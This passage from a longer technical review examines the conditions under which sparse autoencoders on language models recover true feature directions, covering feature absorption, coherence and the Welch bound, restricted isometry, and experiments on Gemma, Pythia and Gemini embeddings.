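The eigenvalue condition excludes atoms that always occur together. If two atoms are each active with probability p, and both with probability s, the smallest eigenvalue of their two-by-two matrix is p − s, the probability that the first occurs without the second. If the algorithm had the right coefficients, each small update would multiply the dictionary's error by (I − ηxxᵀ), where η is the step size. On average, the error would shrink in every direction unless an eigenvalue was zero. If each atom were active in 90% of the cases where the other was, the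 slowest part of the error would shrink about a tenth as fast as it would for rare independent atoms.

The algorithm starts without the right coefficients, so it estimates them by multiplying the sample by a pseudo-inverse of the current dictionary and setting small results to zero. Much of the proof shows that this removes enough of the error. When coefficients can take any value between 0 and 1, the theorem requires weak ones to be uncommon and allows less correlation.

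Language models still violate several of these conditions. The pseudo-inverse can separate the atoms only if they are linearly independent, which rules out dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Together, the second and fourth conditions require every E[x_i²] to be between κγ/m and 2κ/m. For coefficients of 0 or 1, a very rare atom would force γ to be tiny, and the limit on J contains γ⁴. If supports are uniformly random, the theorem also limits the number of active atoms, k, to about m^(1/6), or 6 for m = 32,768, ignoring constants. SAE training also doesn't start from the roughly correct dictionary that the theorem requires.

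The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues allows both correlated features and more atoms than dimensions, but it assumes that training has already found a nearly optimal SAE.

Two features can be very strongly correlated and still occur separately in plenty of samples. If each occurs on one token in 10,000 and 99% of those occurrences are shared, each still appears without the other on one token in a million. In a dataset as large as the one Bricken and colleagues used, that happens thousands of times.

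## What happens when one feature implies another?

Some features occur only when another feature does. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for that word implies the feature "starts with S". The general feature is the *parent* and the specific one is the *child*.

When a child feature implies its parent, the pair's dependence ratio is 1/Pr[parent], because both features are active exactly when the child is. A parent active in 25% of samples gives a ratio of 4, which might be within the unknown constant in the main 2014 theorem of Arora and colleagues. A parent active in 0.1% of samples gives a ratio of 1,000. Their second theorem allows a ratio of n^ε but requires a smaller maximum k. For n = 4,096, a ratio of 1,000 requires an ε of about 0.83, which reduces the maximum k to about 0.25, ignoring constants. Any sample with an active atom exceeds that maximum, so the theorem does not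 apply to such data. Even for the parent active in 25% of samples, the maximum k is only 4.

Chains of implications are worse. "Hash browns" implies "potatoes", which implies "food", and the ratio for all three is 1/(Pr[food] · Pr[potatoes]). If food came up in 1% of texts and potatoes in 0.1%, the ratio would be 100,000. The second theorem requires the ratio for triples to grow more slowly than n^(1/4), which is 8 here.

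### Several dictionaries fit the same data

Data that violate these bounds could still determine the dictionary. But a strict implication also leaves the child's direction open. Let the parent have direction a₁ and coefficient z₁, and the child a₂ and z₂. Then for any number λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

The right-hand side subtracts λa₁ from the child's direction and compensates by changing the parent's coefficient. The new dictionary is as sparse as the old one if the child never occurs without the parent. Otherwise, samples that contain the child but not the parent need an extra active atom.

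Coefficients can't be negative, which restricts λ. Any λ ≥ 0 is allowed and doesn't change which atoms are active in any sample. A negative λ lowers the parent's coefficient, so |λ| can't exceed the smallest ratio z₁/z₂ among the samples that contain the child. Peng and colleagues assume that the parent can be arbitrarily weak compared with the child, which leaves only λ ≥ 0.

If both strengths are always 1, λ can be as low as −1. At λ = −1, the parent's coefficient is zero whenever the child is active, and the child's direction becomes a₁ + a₂. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, their sum has length √2, so its cosine with the parent's direction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, instead of 0.

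Information about the strengths can sometimes determine λ. The main 2014 theorem assumes that coefficients are independent once the support is fixed. If the child's strength varies, only λ = 0 satisfies this assumption, because z₁ + λz₂ is correlated with z₂ for every other λ. If the strengths are constant, the assumption doesn't help determine λ.

### Which supports determine an atom

The ambiguity comes from the supports. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that sparse data determine a dictionary, up to order and scale, under conditions that include the *singleton intersection property*, which requires that all the supports containing a given atom have only that atom in common.

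Samples with a given support lie in the subspace spanned by its atoms, and enough varied samples determine that subspace. If two supports share only one atom, their subspaces normally intersect in a line, which gives the atom's direction. But every support that contains the child also contains the parent, so these subspaces intersect in the plane spanned by both atoms. Samples without the child can still determine the parent's direction, but the child's direction could be a₂ − λa₁ for any λ, where a₁ is the parent's atom and a₂ is the child's.

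The property doesn't require many supports. Suppose 16 atoms are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid and each sample has four active atoms. The eight supports given by the rows and columns are enough, out of 1,820 possible ones, because each atom is the only one in both its row and its column. (The theorem does ask for more than 5,460 samples per support in this case.)

A few exceptions to an implication can therefore make the child identifiable. "Wimbledon" usually implies tennis, but it is also a district of London, so some texts use the word without discussing tennis. The implication from the word "short" to starting with S has no such exceptions, because the word always starts with S.

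### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) were the first to show what SAEs do when one feature strictly implies another. Their toy model had four perpendicular features of strength 1, one active in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty learned all of them perfectly.

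In the next experiment, one of the rarer features (the child) occurred only together with the common one (the parent). The parent's latent kept the correct direction but stopped firing when the child was active, and the child's latent learned the direction a₁ + a₂, as if λ were −1. This pattern is called *feature absorption*. The SAE still learned the two unrelated features perfectly.

The L1 penalty explains this outcome. Chanin and colleagues consider a gradual version with λ = −δ, where δ goes from 0 to 1. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, but when both features are active, the sum of the latents' values falls from 2 to 2 − δ. Many SAEs require decoder directions to have length 1, but their proof does not. With that requirement, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ increases, so full absorption still has the lowest penalty.

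Absorption also occurs in milder forms:

- **Varying strengths.** When the parent's strength varied slightly around 1, the child's latent absorbed about 0.78 of the parent. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 to supply the rest. When the parent's strength was 0.75, its latent didn't fire at all.
- **Occasional exceptions.** When 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 if both features were active.

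A BatchTopK SAE also absorbed features, even though it has no L1 penalty. The toy model had 12 features, and the SAE had an L0 of 2. At the stated frequencies, an average of 2.14 features were active per sample, so representing them with the true dictionary required slightly more active latents than the SAE could use. With absorption, the SAE needed an average of only 1.90. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a BatchTopK SAE with a sufficient L0 would absorb features.

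### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2b, using the first letter of a word as the parent feature. They prompted the model for a word's first letter and trained a linear classifier for each letter on the activation at the word. They then searched public SAEs for the latent that best matched each classifier.

In one SAE, a latent for "starts with S" fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less likely to answer "S" when asked for the word's first letter. But it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of the latent along the direction that a classifier used to detect an initial S. So the model represented and used the first letter of "short" even though the SAE's latent for that letter did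 not fire.

The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, compared with 0.71 in the toy model. A cosine this low is consistent with a child feature that is much stronger than its parent. If the child has strength t and the parent has strength s, a direction that completely absorbs the parent has a cosine of s/√(s² + t²) with the parent's direction. The "short" latent also fired about five times as strongly as the latent for S, so the two contributed similar amounts of the S direction.

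Chanin and colleagues counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs. They included a case only if the usual latents for a letter were completely inactive and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. This excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction, so the counts are conservative. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK designs on other models. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0.

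A higher L0 didn't produce clean letter latents either. At low L0, these latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. At high L0, they missed fewer but fired on more wrong words.

### When nested latents are unstable

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives absorption from a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty. The analysis assumes the best possible coefficients for each sample, so it does not account for the limitations of an SAE's encoder.

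For two latents d and e, let z_e be the value of e and M its average. The condition requires the negative of the cosine between d and e to lie between the smallest and largest values of (z_e − M)/M over all samples in which d is silent.

If d is a parent and e its child, e is silent whenever d is, so the only value is −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, making the two directions identical. At any other angle, the SAE can lower its loss by changing the latents slightly, for example by absorbing a little of the parent into the child. So in an optimal SAE, no latent fires only when another latent is active.

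Absorption satisfies the condition. In the four-feature toy model, the parent's latent doesn't fire when the child's does, so the values range from −1 to 19, which includes the required value of −0.71. Feature splitting works similarly, by replacing a parent with several latents that don't fire together.

Dorrell tested pairs of latents from an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million pairs violated the condition on the SAE's training data or on English Wikipedia, but some did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so often that it was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was. The absence of strictly nested latents on the training data is therefore expected from the L1 objective, and isn't evidence that the language model has no hierarchies.

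The test is also very sensitive to exceptions, since a pair usually passes if a rare child fires without its parent in even one sample. Looser nesting seems to be common, at least in TopK SAEs. In a Gemini embedding SAE with 131,072 latents, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which the general latent was active in at least 70% of the specific latent's samples. One chain went from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns".

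### A recovery theorem for hierarchies

Peng and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large SAE can recover both parents and children. This theorem extends their recovery principle for common atoms to families of one parent and two children. It keeps that principle's assumptions about the dictionary, the SAE and the freely varying strengths, but makes new ones about which atoms are active together:

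- Every sample contains the same number of families, and each contributes its parent and exactly one child.
- Each child has at least a fixed chance of being the active one.
- For any two families, the first appears without the second in at least a fixed fraction of its samples.

For every sufficiently common family, the SAE then has a separate latent for the parent and for each of the two children, and each latent fires on almost the same samples as its feature. A family is sufficiently common if its frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of the families that don't fit into the SAE at three latents each.

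The proof intersects supports, as Garfinkle and Hillar do. The supports that contain the parent share only the parent, which identifies one latent. Those that contain a given child share the parent and that child, which identifies two latents. One is the parent's, so the other must be the child's.

This argument determines when the child's latent fires, but not the latent's direction, which can still be a₂ − λa₁ with λ > 0. Adding such a direction to an activation to strengthen "potatoes" would also weaken "food".

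The varying strengths are essential. Suppose a family consists of "pet", "dog" and "cat". If all strengths were 1, two latents for "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" would reconstruct every sample perfectly with only one active at a time, so adding a separate "pet" latent to a larger SAE would improve neither reconstruction nor sparsity. If the strengths vary independently, a single latent can't match those of both "pet" and "dog".

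If the two directions are perpendicular and both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the "pet + dog" latent alone still captures 7/8 of the average squared length of the family's contribution. An SAE whose L0 is too low would therefore reduce its error more by using its next latent on a different family.

### Parents that disappear and return

The theorem suggests that parent features that disappear as SAEs grow should return in still larger ones. To test this, Peng and colleagues used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and biological species. For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold that matched it best on half of the data, then measured the match on the other half. The average match was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies.

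For words starting with "a", the parent did disappear and return. For each prefix, the table gives the share of words on which the chosen "a" latent fired in SAEs for Gemini embeddings.

| Number of latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the words that the "a" latent missed. Their directions also contained part of the "a" direction, as they would if they had absorbed it. The largest SAE also had latents for these prefixes, but its "a" latent still fired alongside them.

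Latents that have absorbed the same parent should also point in similar directions. Among the latents for "a" prefixes, the median pairwise cosine was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the largest SAE, with 131,072. If the latents are otherwise perpendicular, a pairwise cosine of 0.144 implies a cosine of about 0.38 between each latent and the parent. Most of this shared direction seems to be absent from the latents in the largest SAE.

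But the largest SAE also had a higher L0, and the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same L0. The return of the "a" latent is therefore better evidence that a low L0 causes absorption than that greater size alone removes it. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption was more common at low L0.

### Why the theorems disagree about absorption

The theoretical results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the loss and the strengths.

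| | Chanin and colleagues | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared error plus L1 penalty | Squared error plus L1 penalty | Squared error only |
| Limit on active latents | None, but activity costs more | None, but activity costs more | Number of active atoms |
| Strengths | All equal to 1 | Any | Vary freely between 0 and 1 |
| Result | Absorption lowers the loss | Strictly nested latents are not optimal | Latents match the firing patterns of parents and children |

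Under the assumptions of Peng and colleagues, using a second latent for the same family adds no penalty as long as the total number of latents in use stays within the limit, but an L1 objective always penalizes it. Varying strengths alone therefore don't prevent absorption.

For example, suppose the parent and child features are perpendicular, their strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the child's latent absorbs a small fraction δ of the parent. In samples with both features, this lowers the average sum of the latents' values by about δ/2. It causes error when the parent is weaker than the amount of it that the child's latent adds, but the mean squared error is only δ³/12. If w is the weight on the L1 penalty, the best δ is roughly √(2w) for small w, so reducing w to a quarter of its value would only halve the absorption.

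## Are the feature directions far enough apart?

Two atoms that rarely occur together can still be hard to tell apart if they point in nearly the same direction. Most of the recovery theorems therefore limit a dictionary's *coherence*, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its atoms.

Coherence also appears in a classical rule about dictionaries that are already known. If

k < (1 + 1/coherence)/2,

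then no activation has two different explanations with at most k atoms each. To see why, suppose an activation did have two. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. Let c be the size of its largest coefficient. Along the direction of the atom with that coefficient, the other atoms have to cancel c. There are at most 2k − 1 of them, and each contributes at most c times the coherence. So (2k − 1) × coherence must be at least 1, which the rule excludes.

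The rule is very conservative. The toy dictionary with n = 4 and m = 5 has a coherence of 0.5, so the rule guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. But any four of its five atoms are linearly independent, so explanations with two atoms are also unique.

### The Welch bound

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, some of them have to overlap. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

coherence ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))).

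A lower bound on the largest cosine between atoms follows from the m × m matrix of their inner products. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to m, and at most n of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/n. The squared inner products have the same sum. Subtracting the m inner products of atoms with themselves and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives a minimum for the average squared cosine, and the largest squared cosine must be at least as large.

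Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, where n = 768. The Welch bound at this size is 0.033, so even the best possible dictionary satisfies the uniqueness rule only up to k = 15. Their SAEs use 40 latents per sample, and the rule can cover k = 40 only if the dictionary has at most 875 atoms.

Random directions have much higher coherence than the best possible ones. With the same n and m, their coherence is typically about 0.19 (a common approximation, √(4 ln m/n), gives 0.21). The table shows the same calculation for two larger cases.

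| n | m | Lowest possible coherence | Largest k covered | Coherence of random directions | Largest k covered | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.033 | 15 | 0.19 | 3 | L0 of 40 (Pythia-160M) |
| 2,304 | 32,768 | 0.020 | 25 | 0.12 | 4 | estimated k of about 200 (Gemma-2-2b) |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.015 | 33 | 0.10 | 5 | L0 of 128 (largest SAEs of Peng and colleagues) |

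So the worst-case guarantee fails for dictionaries of these sizes, regardless of the language model's activations. The incoherence condition in the 2014 theorem of Arora and colleagues is easier to satisfy, because it allows μ (the coherence times √n) to grow like log n. For the random dictionary with n = 768, μ is about 5.3, which is below ln n (about 6.6). But a larger μ lowers that theorem's limit on k. With the unknown constant set to 1, the limit √n/(μ ln n) is about 0.8, compared with about 4 for μ = 1.

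Coherence depends on a single pair of atoms, so one pair with high overlap can make a good dictionary look bad, as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. The *Babel function* instead adds up the overlaps between one atom and a group of others. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) describes it as better suited to measuring how overlap affects sparse explanations, but it still adds the overlaps as if none of them cancel. In the random dictionary with n = 768, the overlaps between an atom and its eight or nine closest neighbours add up to 1, so replacing coherence with the Babel function extends the uniqueness argument only to about k = 4.

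### Why restricted isometry allows more active atoms

Restricted isometry takes cancellation into account. It requires

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every coefficient vector x with at most a given number of nonzero entries. If this holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, explanations with k atoms are unique, and small errors in the activation cause only small errors in the coefficients.

Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once n exceeds a constant times k·log(m/k). The permitted k therefore grows almost in proportion to n, whereas the Welch bound keeps the coherence rule's limit on k near √n/2. The constant matters at realistic sizes. A standard proof bounds the failure probability for each set of 2k atoms and adds up these bounds. For n = 768 and m = 4,096, it works for k up to about 20, which is well above 3 but below 40.

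Without noise, random directions would allow a k of 384, because any 768 of them are linearly independent with probability 1. But some different combinations of 384 directions would give almost identical activations, so a small reconstruction error would make them indistinguishable.

Researchers can't check restricted isometry on a real decoder by testing every set of latents it covers. For k = 40, the condition covers all sets of 80 latents, and a dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 10¹⁷⁰ of them. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all dictionaries is unlikely to exist. A random sample of sets could miss the few that fail.

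### How similar are the decoder directions?

Typical overlaps between latents are small. Nelson and colleagues measured the overlap among the 80 latents with the largest readings for an activation. On Pythia-160M, their result corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine as a guide to L0. This average also describes typical pairs and gives little information about the pairs that overlap most.

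For each latent in several SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Michaud and colleagues found the latent with the most similar decoder direction. These nearest neighbours were much closer than those of random directions, which would have a cosine of around 0.08 or 0.09. Few were extremely close, but in some SAEs 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Under the coherence rule, a single such pair limits k to 1.

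Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. For each pair of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine between the encoder directions by the cosine between the decoder directions. A latent's score is its largest product with any other latent. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, so both cosines must be larger than 0.9 in absolute value. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs among the dense latents. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and for GPT-2 and Gemma. It applies to a small part of the dictionary, because few latents are this dense.

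These measurements describe latents, and training could produce every one of these extreme pairs even if the atoms were far apart.

### Where the high similarities come from

Opposed pairs arise because most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients. To avoid them, *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the readings with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In the paper's example, one latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Opposed pairs probably also explain why, in the simulations by Michaud and colleagues, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension when a feature varied in strength.

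A pair of latents with nearly opposite directions violates restricted isometry as badly as possible, because adding the two at equal strength gives almost zero. This is easy to fix by merging the pair into one atom with a signed coefficient, which the classical theorems allow.

Some near-identical pairs matter even less. In the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, which had about 262,000 latents, the neighbours with a cosine above 0.97 never activated across more than 250 million tokens, so removing them would leave the reconstructions unchanged. In SAEs for the image model Inception-v1, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, which could be duplicates. An L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates, because splitting a feature's strength between two identical latents leaves the penalty the same.

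Absorption also creates moderate similarities, since latents that absorb the same parent all contain part of its direction. *Composition*, in which one latent stands for a combination of independent features, has the same effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "blue circle", and would then need only one active latent per object. If the six features are perpendicular and equally strong, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5.

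The nine latents also fail to give unique explanations, because

blue square + red circle = blue circle + red square.

If a text mentions a blue square and a red circle, an SAE with these latents can't represent which colour goes with which shape. The six original features don't record the pairing either, but they don't create this ambiguity within the dictionary.

Leask and colleagues tested for composition in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They also added latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Latents whose cosine with every existing latent was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, while more similar ones usually made it worse, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

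However, two latents can have a high cosine without being redundant. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that decoder similarity and firing-pattern similarity can vary independently, even when reconstruction is exact.

The language model itself may also store related concepts along similar directions, as the small networks of Prieto and colleagues did with "December" and "Christmas". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes that features are perpendicular across the levels of a hierarchy but can overlap within a level. It therefore uses an SAE that selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* applies this method to vision models and reports little overlap across the dictionary as a whole but more among latents selected for the same input. If the true atoms behave like this, overlap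 is greater among atoms that are active together, where it does the most harm.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises similar decoder directions during training to reduce absorption and composition. The penalty also applies where the language model's own feature directions overlap, so it could push correct latents away from their atoms.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, applied a similar penalty to an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The penalty reduced overlap without lowering the model's accuracy on maths problems. When they replaced a latent for one first name with a latent for another, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the outputs with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty. They also retrained the language model around the SAE, so the results show that a language model can work well with less overlap,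 but the original activations may still have contained overlapping atoms.

### Overlaps that add up

The 2015 theorem of Arora and colleagues also limits the spectral norm, because a direction shared by many atoms can cause large update errors even when every pairwise cosine is small. Suppose 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions all have a cosine of 0.1 with one shared direction and are otherwise random. In that theorem's algorithm, the shared direction adds an update error of about k × 0.1³, or 0.04 for k = 40, which is tolerable because the correct atom contributes about 1. If the cosine were 0.3, the error would also be about 1, and every column would drift towards the shared direction.

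Subtracting the average activation, as an SAE's bias can do, doesn't remove this shared part from the atoms, because the activation still extends further along the shared direction when the active atoms are stronger than usual. An SAE could handle this with one dense latent that points along the shared direction and grows with the total strength of the active atoms. Sun and colleagues found dense latents that lie almost entirely in the first few principal components of the activations, where a strong shared direction would show up, but those components could have other causes.

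Another option is to rescale the space so that no direction is more crowded than the rest. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) measures angles after such a rescaling and reports that the decoder directions of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are nearly perpendicular. Much of this follows from the rescaling itself, which brings the average squared cosine of any dictionary close to the Welch minimum if the rescaled directions have similar lengths. Rescaling can't lower the coherence below the Welch bound, because the directions still share the same n dimensions. Still, rescaling activations before learning a dictionary is allowed, so a crowded direction alone needn't prevent recovery.

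### Isometry only on observed supports

Most combinations of concepts never occur, so requiring isometry for every possible support seems excessive. Nelson and colleagues therefore draw two samples at random, combine their supports, and require isometry only for the latents in the combined set. Random directions do well on this weaker condition. For a typical set of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the squared length of a combination stays between about 0.46 and 1.75 times that of its coefficient vector, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.75. A pair of latents with opposed directions still violates the condition, because one latent may be active in the first sample and the other in the second.

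Their main theorem compares two SAEs trained on the same data. It concludes that the two have nearly the same decoder directions and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign, if both meet these conditions:

- **Isometry.** The condition on combined supports holds with δ below 1.
- **Richness.** For every latent, some two observed supports have only that latent in common. Any two latents also occur in separate supports that don't overlap.
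- **Diversity.** Within each support, the strengths vary in all k dimensions. Formally, they cover some region of positive volume with at least a fixed probability density.
- **Accuracy.** The reconstruction error is below a small limit on every sample.

The differences between the SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

In the proof, samples with the same support lie close to a k-dimensional subspace, which both SAEs must fit. Isometry keeps different subspaces apart, so each subspace in one SAE has a counterpart in the other. Two supports that share only one latent then identify that latent's direction, as in Garfinkle and Hillar's argument. The richness condition therefore excludes a latent that fires only when its parent does, because any two supports that share it also share the parent.

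After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean and found that their original diversity condition was too weak. It guaranteed enough varied samples for each support in the first SAE, but the second SAE could have divided those samples among several supports. The stronger condition above fixes this. The Lean proof also showed that the requirement about non-overlapping supports is unnecessary.

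Current SAEs are far from meeting the accuracy condition. For k = 40 and activations of length 1, the theorem requires the error to have a length below about 0.007, or a squared error below about 0.00004, even with δ = 0 and the most favourable strengths. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.148. The limit is probably much stricter than necessary, since one of their SAEs on synthetic data was almost perfectly consistent across seeds despite a squared error of 0.001, which is also above the limit.

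The theorem guarantees that SAEs agree with each other, but not that they recover the true atoms. A separate result in the paper shows why Nelson and colleagues compare codes as well as dictionaries. If four latents lie in one plane, an SAE can represent any point in that plane with the first two or with the other two, so two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and errors but activate different latents.

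### What better conditioning achieved

To estimate how well a decoder meets the isometry condition, Nelson and colleagues take the 2k latents with the largest readings for an activation, which tend to be the most likely to interfere. They compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between these latents and average their squared distances from 1. The score is zero for perpendicular latents and about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. Because the score is an average, it can't show that δ is below 1. For example, a score of 0.114 is compatible with eight of the 80 eigenvalues being zero, and a single zero eigenvalue would make δ at least 1.

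They then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative coefficients, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed, then added a penalty on the conditioning score, and finally used an encoder that refines its estimate five times. They trained each version from several seeds on Pythia-160M and on synthetic data with 40 of 4,096 atoms active. The synthetic atoms were either random or clustered.

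The table shows how well SAEs from different seeds agreed. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one, after matching the latents.

| SAE | Support overlap, random atoms | Support overlap, clustered atoms | Support overlap, Pythia | Conditioning score, Pythia | Decoder cosine, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.183 | 0.81 |
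| With negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.183 | 0.87 |
| With conditioning penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.114 | 0.86 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.132 | 0.80 |

Allowing negative coefficients helped everywhere, though not on every measure. On Pythia, it raised the number of shared latents from roughly 23 to 31 out of 40 but left the conditioning score unchanged, so opposed pairs were probably not the main source of overlap there. Reconstruction got slightly worse, with squared error rising from 0.166 to 0.177, although Zhu and colleagues found improvements on most of their tests.

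The penalty lowered the Pythia score almost to that of random directions, but support overlap also fell, from 0.63 to 0.53. When Nelson and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the SAE's encoder with a standard sparse-coding algorithm, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47. With the SAE's own encoder on DINOv2, a vision model, it raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. So better conditioning can make codes more stable, but it doesn't do so consistently.

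On the clustered synthetic data, the five-step encoder gave the most consistent codes and dictionaries, even though its conditioning score of 0.230 was much worse than the previous version's 0.095. The true atoms in that data overlap, so the atoms of any dictionary close to them presumably must overlap too. A penalty that spreads the latents out can therefore make the true atoms harder to recover.

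On Pythia, the five-step encoder had low error but the least overlap between supports. It also reduced the overlap from 0.47 to 0.34 when the sparse-coding algorithm chose the supports, so the dictionaries themselves had become less suitable for consistent codes. The same happened on DINOv2. The disagreement between seeds is milder when measured by the strengths of matched latents, which had a relative difference of 0.30, compared with 0.26 before the change and 0.49 for the original TopK SAE. Much of the disagreement may therefore involve weak latents.

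Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution for the stronger encoder, and add that 4,096 latents may be too few. Real activations may also have several sparse explanations that are nearly equally good, so that an encoder with more freedom finds different ones from different seeds. The four versions were almost equally accurate (0.906 to 0.909) in a test of how well a few latents identify labelled concepts, so this test wouldn't have revealed how much their consistency differed.

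## Do feature strengths and reconstruction errors fit the theory?

The remaining assumptions concern how strongly each active atom enters an activation and the error left after all atoms are accounted for. The main 2014 theorem of Arora and colleagues assumes that the coefficients are bounded, mean-zero and independent given the support, and that the noise is Gaussian and unrelated to the dictionary. Language models probably violate all of these conditions, but some violations do more harm than others.

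### Weak activations

SAEs can't show whether a language model's coefficients have a minimum strength. A JumpReLU latent outputs either zero or a value above its threshold, so the gap above zero comes from the SAE. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty can output arbitrarily small values, but some of these may be spurious. In Deng and colleagues' synthetic data, counting them gave too high an estimate of the number of active atoms.

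*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) examines a latent that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", taken from an autoencoder with no threshold or sparsity penalty. Of 128,000 values, 99% were smaller than 0.00002, and the rest formed a tail. Other latents had roughly the same distribution, with no obvious point at which to set a minimum strength. However, these latents multiply linear readings together, which makes small values even smaller.

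Typical strengths also differ between latents. Gao and colleagues computed each latent's average squared activation over all tokens. The logarithms of these averages had heavier tails than a Gaussian. The logarithms of the firing rates looked approximately Gaussian, so the heavier tails probably come from differences in strength. Ruetz and Schnass assume that the strengths of all atoms come from the same distribution, and leave the more general case to future work.

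Their theorem also imposes stricter conditions when some feature strengths are much smaller than others. Let γ be the smallest possible strength divided by the largest. The permitted coherence and the permitted distance of the starting dictionary from the true one both shrink roughly in proportion to γ, and the required number of samples grows as 1/γ⁴. If the smallest strength is a tenth of the largest, the theorem requires about 10,000 times as many samples as when all strengths are equal. If strengths can be arbitrarily close to zero, the theorem gives no guarantee.

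Weak activations are more of a problem for finding the support than for learning the dictionary. With 200 active atoms of strength 1 in 2,304 dimensions, interference along a random direction is typically about 0.29, so an encoder that relies on inner products will often miss an atom with a strength of 0.2. But the atom may be strong in other samples, which can determine its direction. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues allows arbitrarily small strengths, as does the 2014 theorem of Agarwal and colleagues. Ruetz and Schnass point out that the 2014 theorem needs a starting dictionary much closer to the true one, and that the clustering method proposed for finding it requires a minimum strength. They take this as a sign that convergence from further away also needs a minimum strength.

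### Why positive strengths upset the inner-product test

Most SAEs output no negative values, so the average strength of an active latent is positive by construction. Opposed pairs of dense latents suggest that some directions in language models have both positive and negative coefficients. But a feature such as "Wimbledon" has no obvious opposite, so its coefficient is probably never negative.

In the 2014 algorithm's test for a shared atom, the inner product of two samples with no atom in common is a sum of k² small terms, and it has to stay below ½. Suppose active strengths are independent and have an average of κ. The expected value of the sum is then

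κ² · k² · (average cosine between the atoms of one sample and those of the other).

This is zero when κ is zero, whatever the cosines are, but when κ is positive, even a small average cosine adds up over k² terms.

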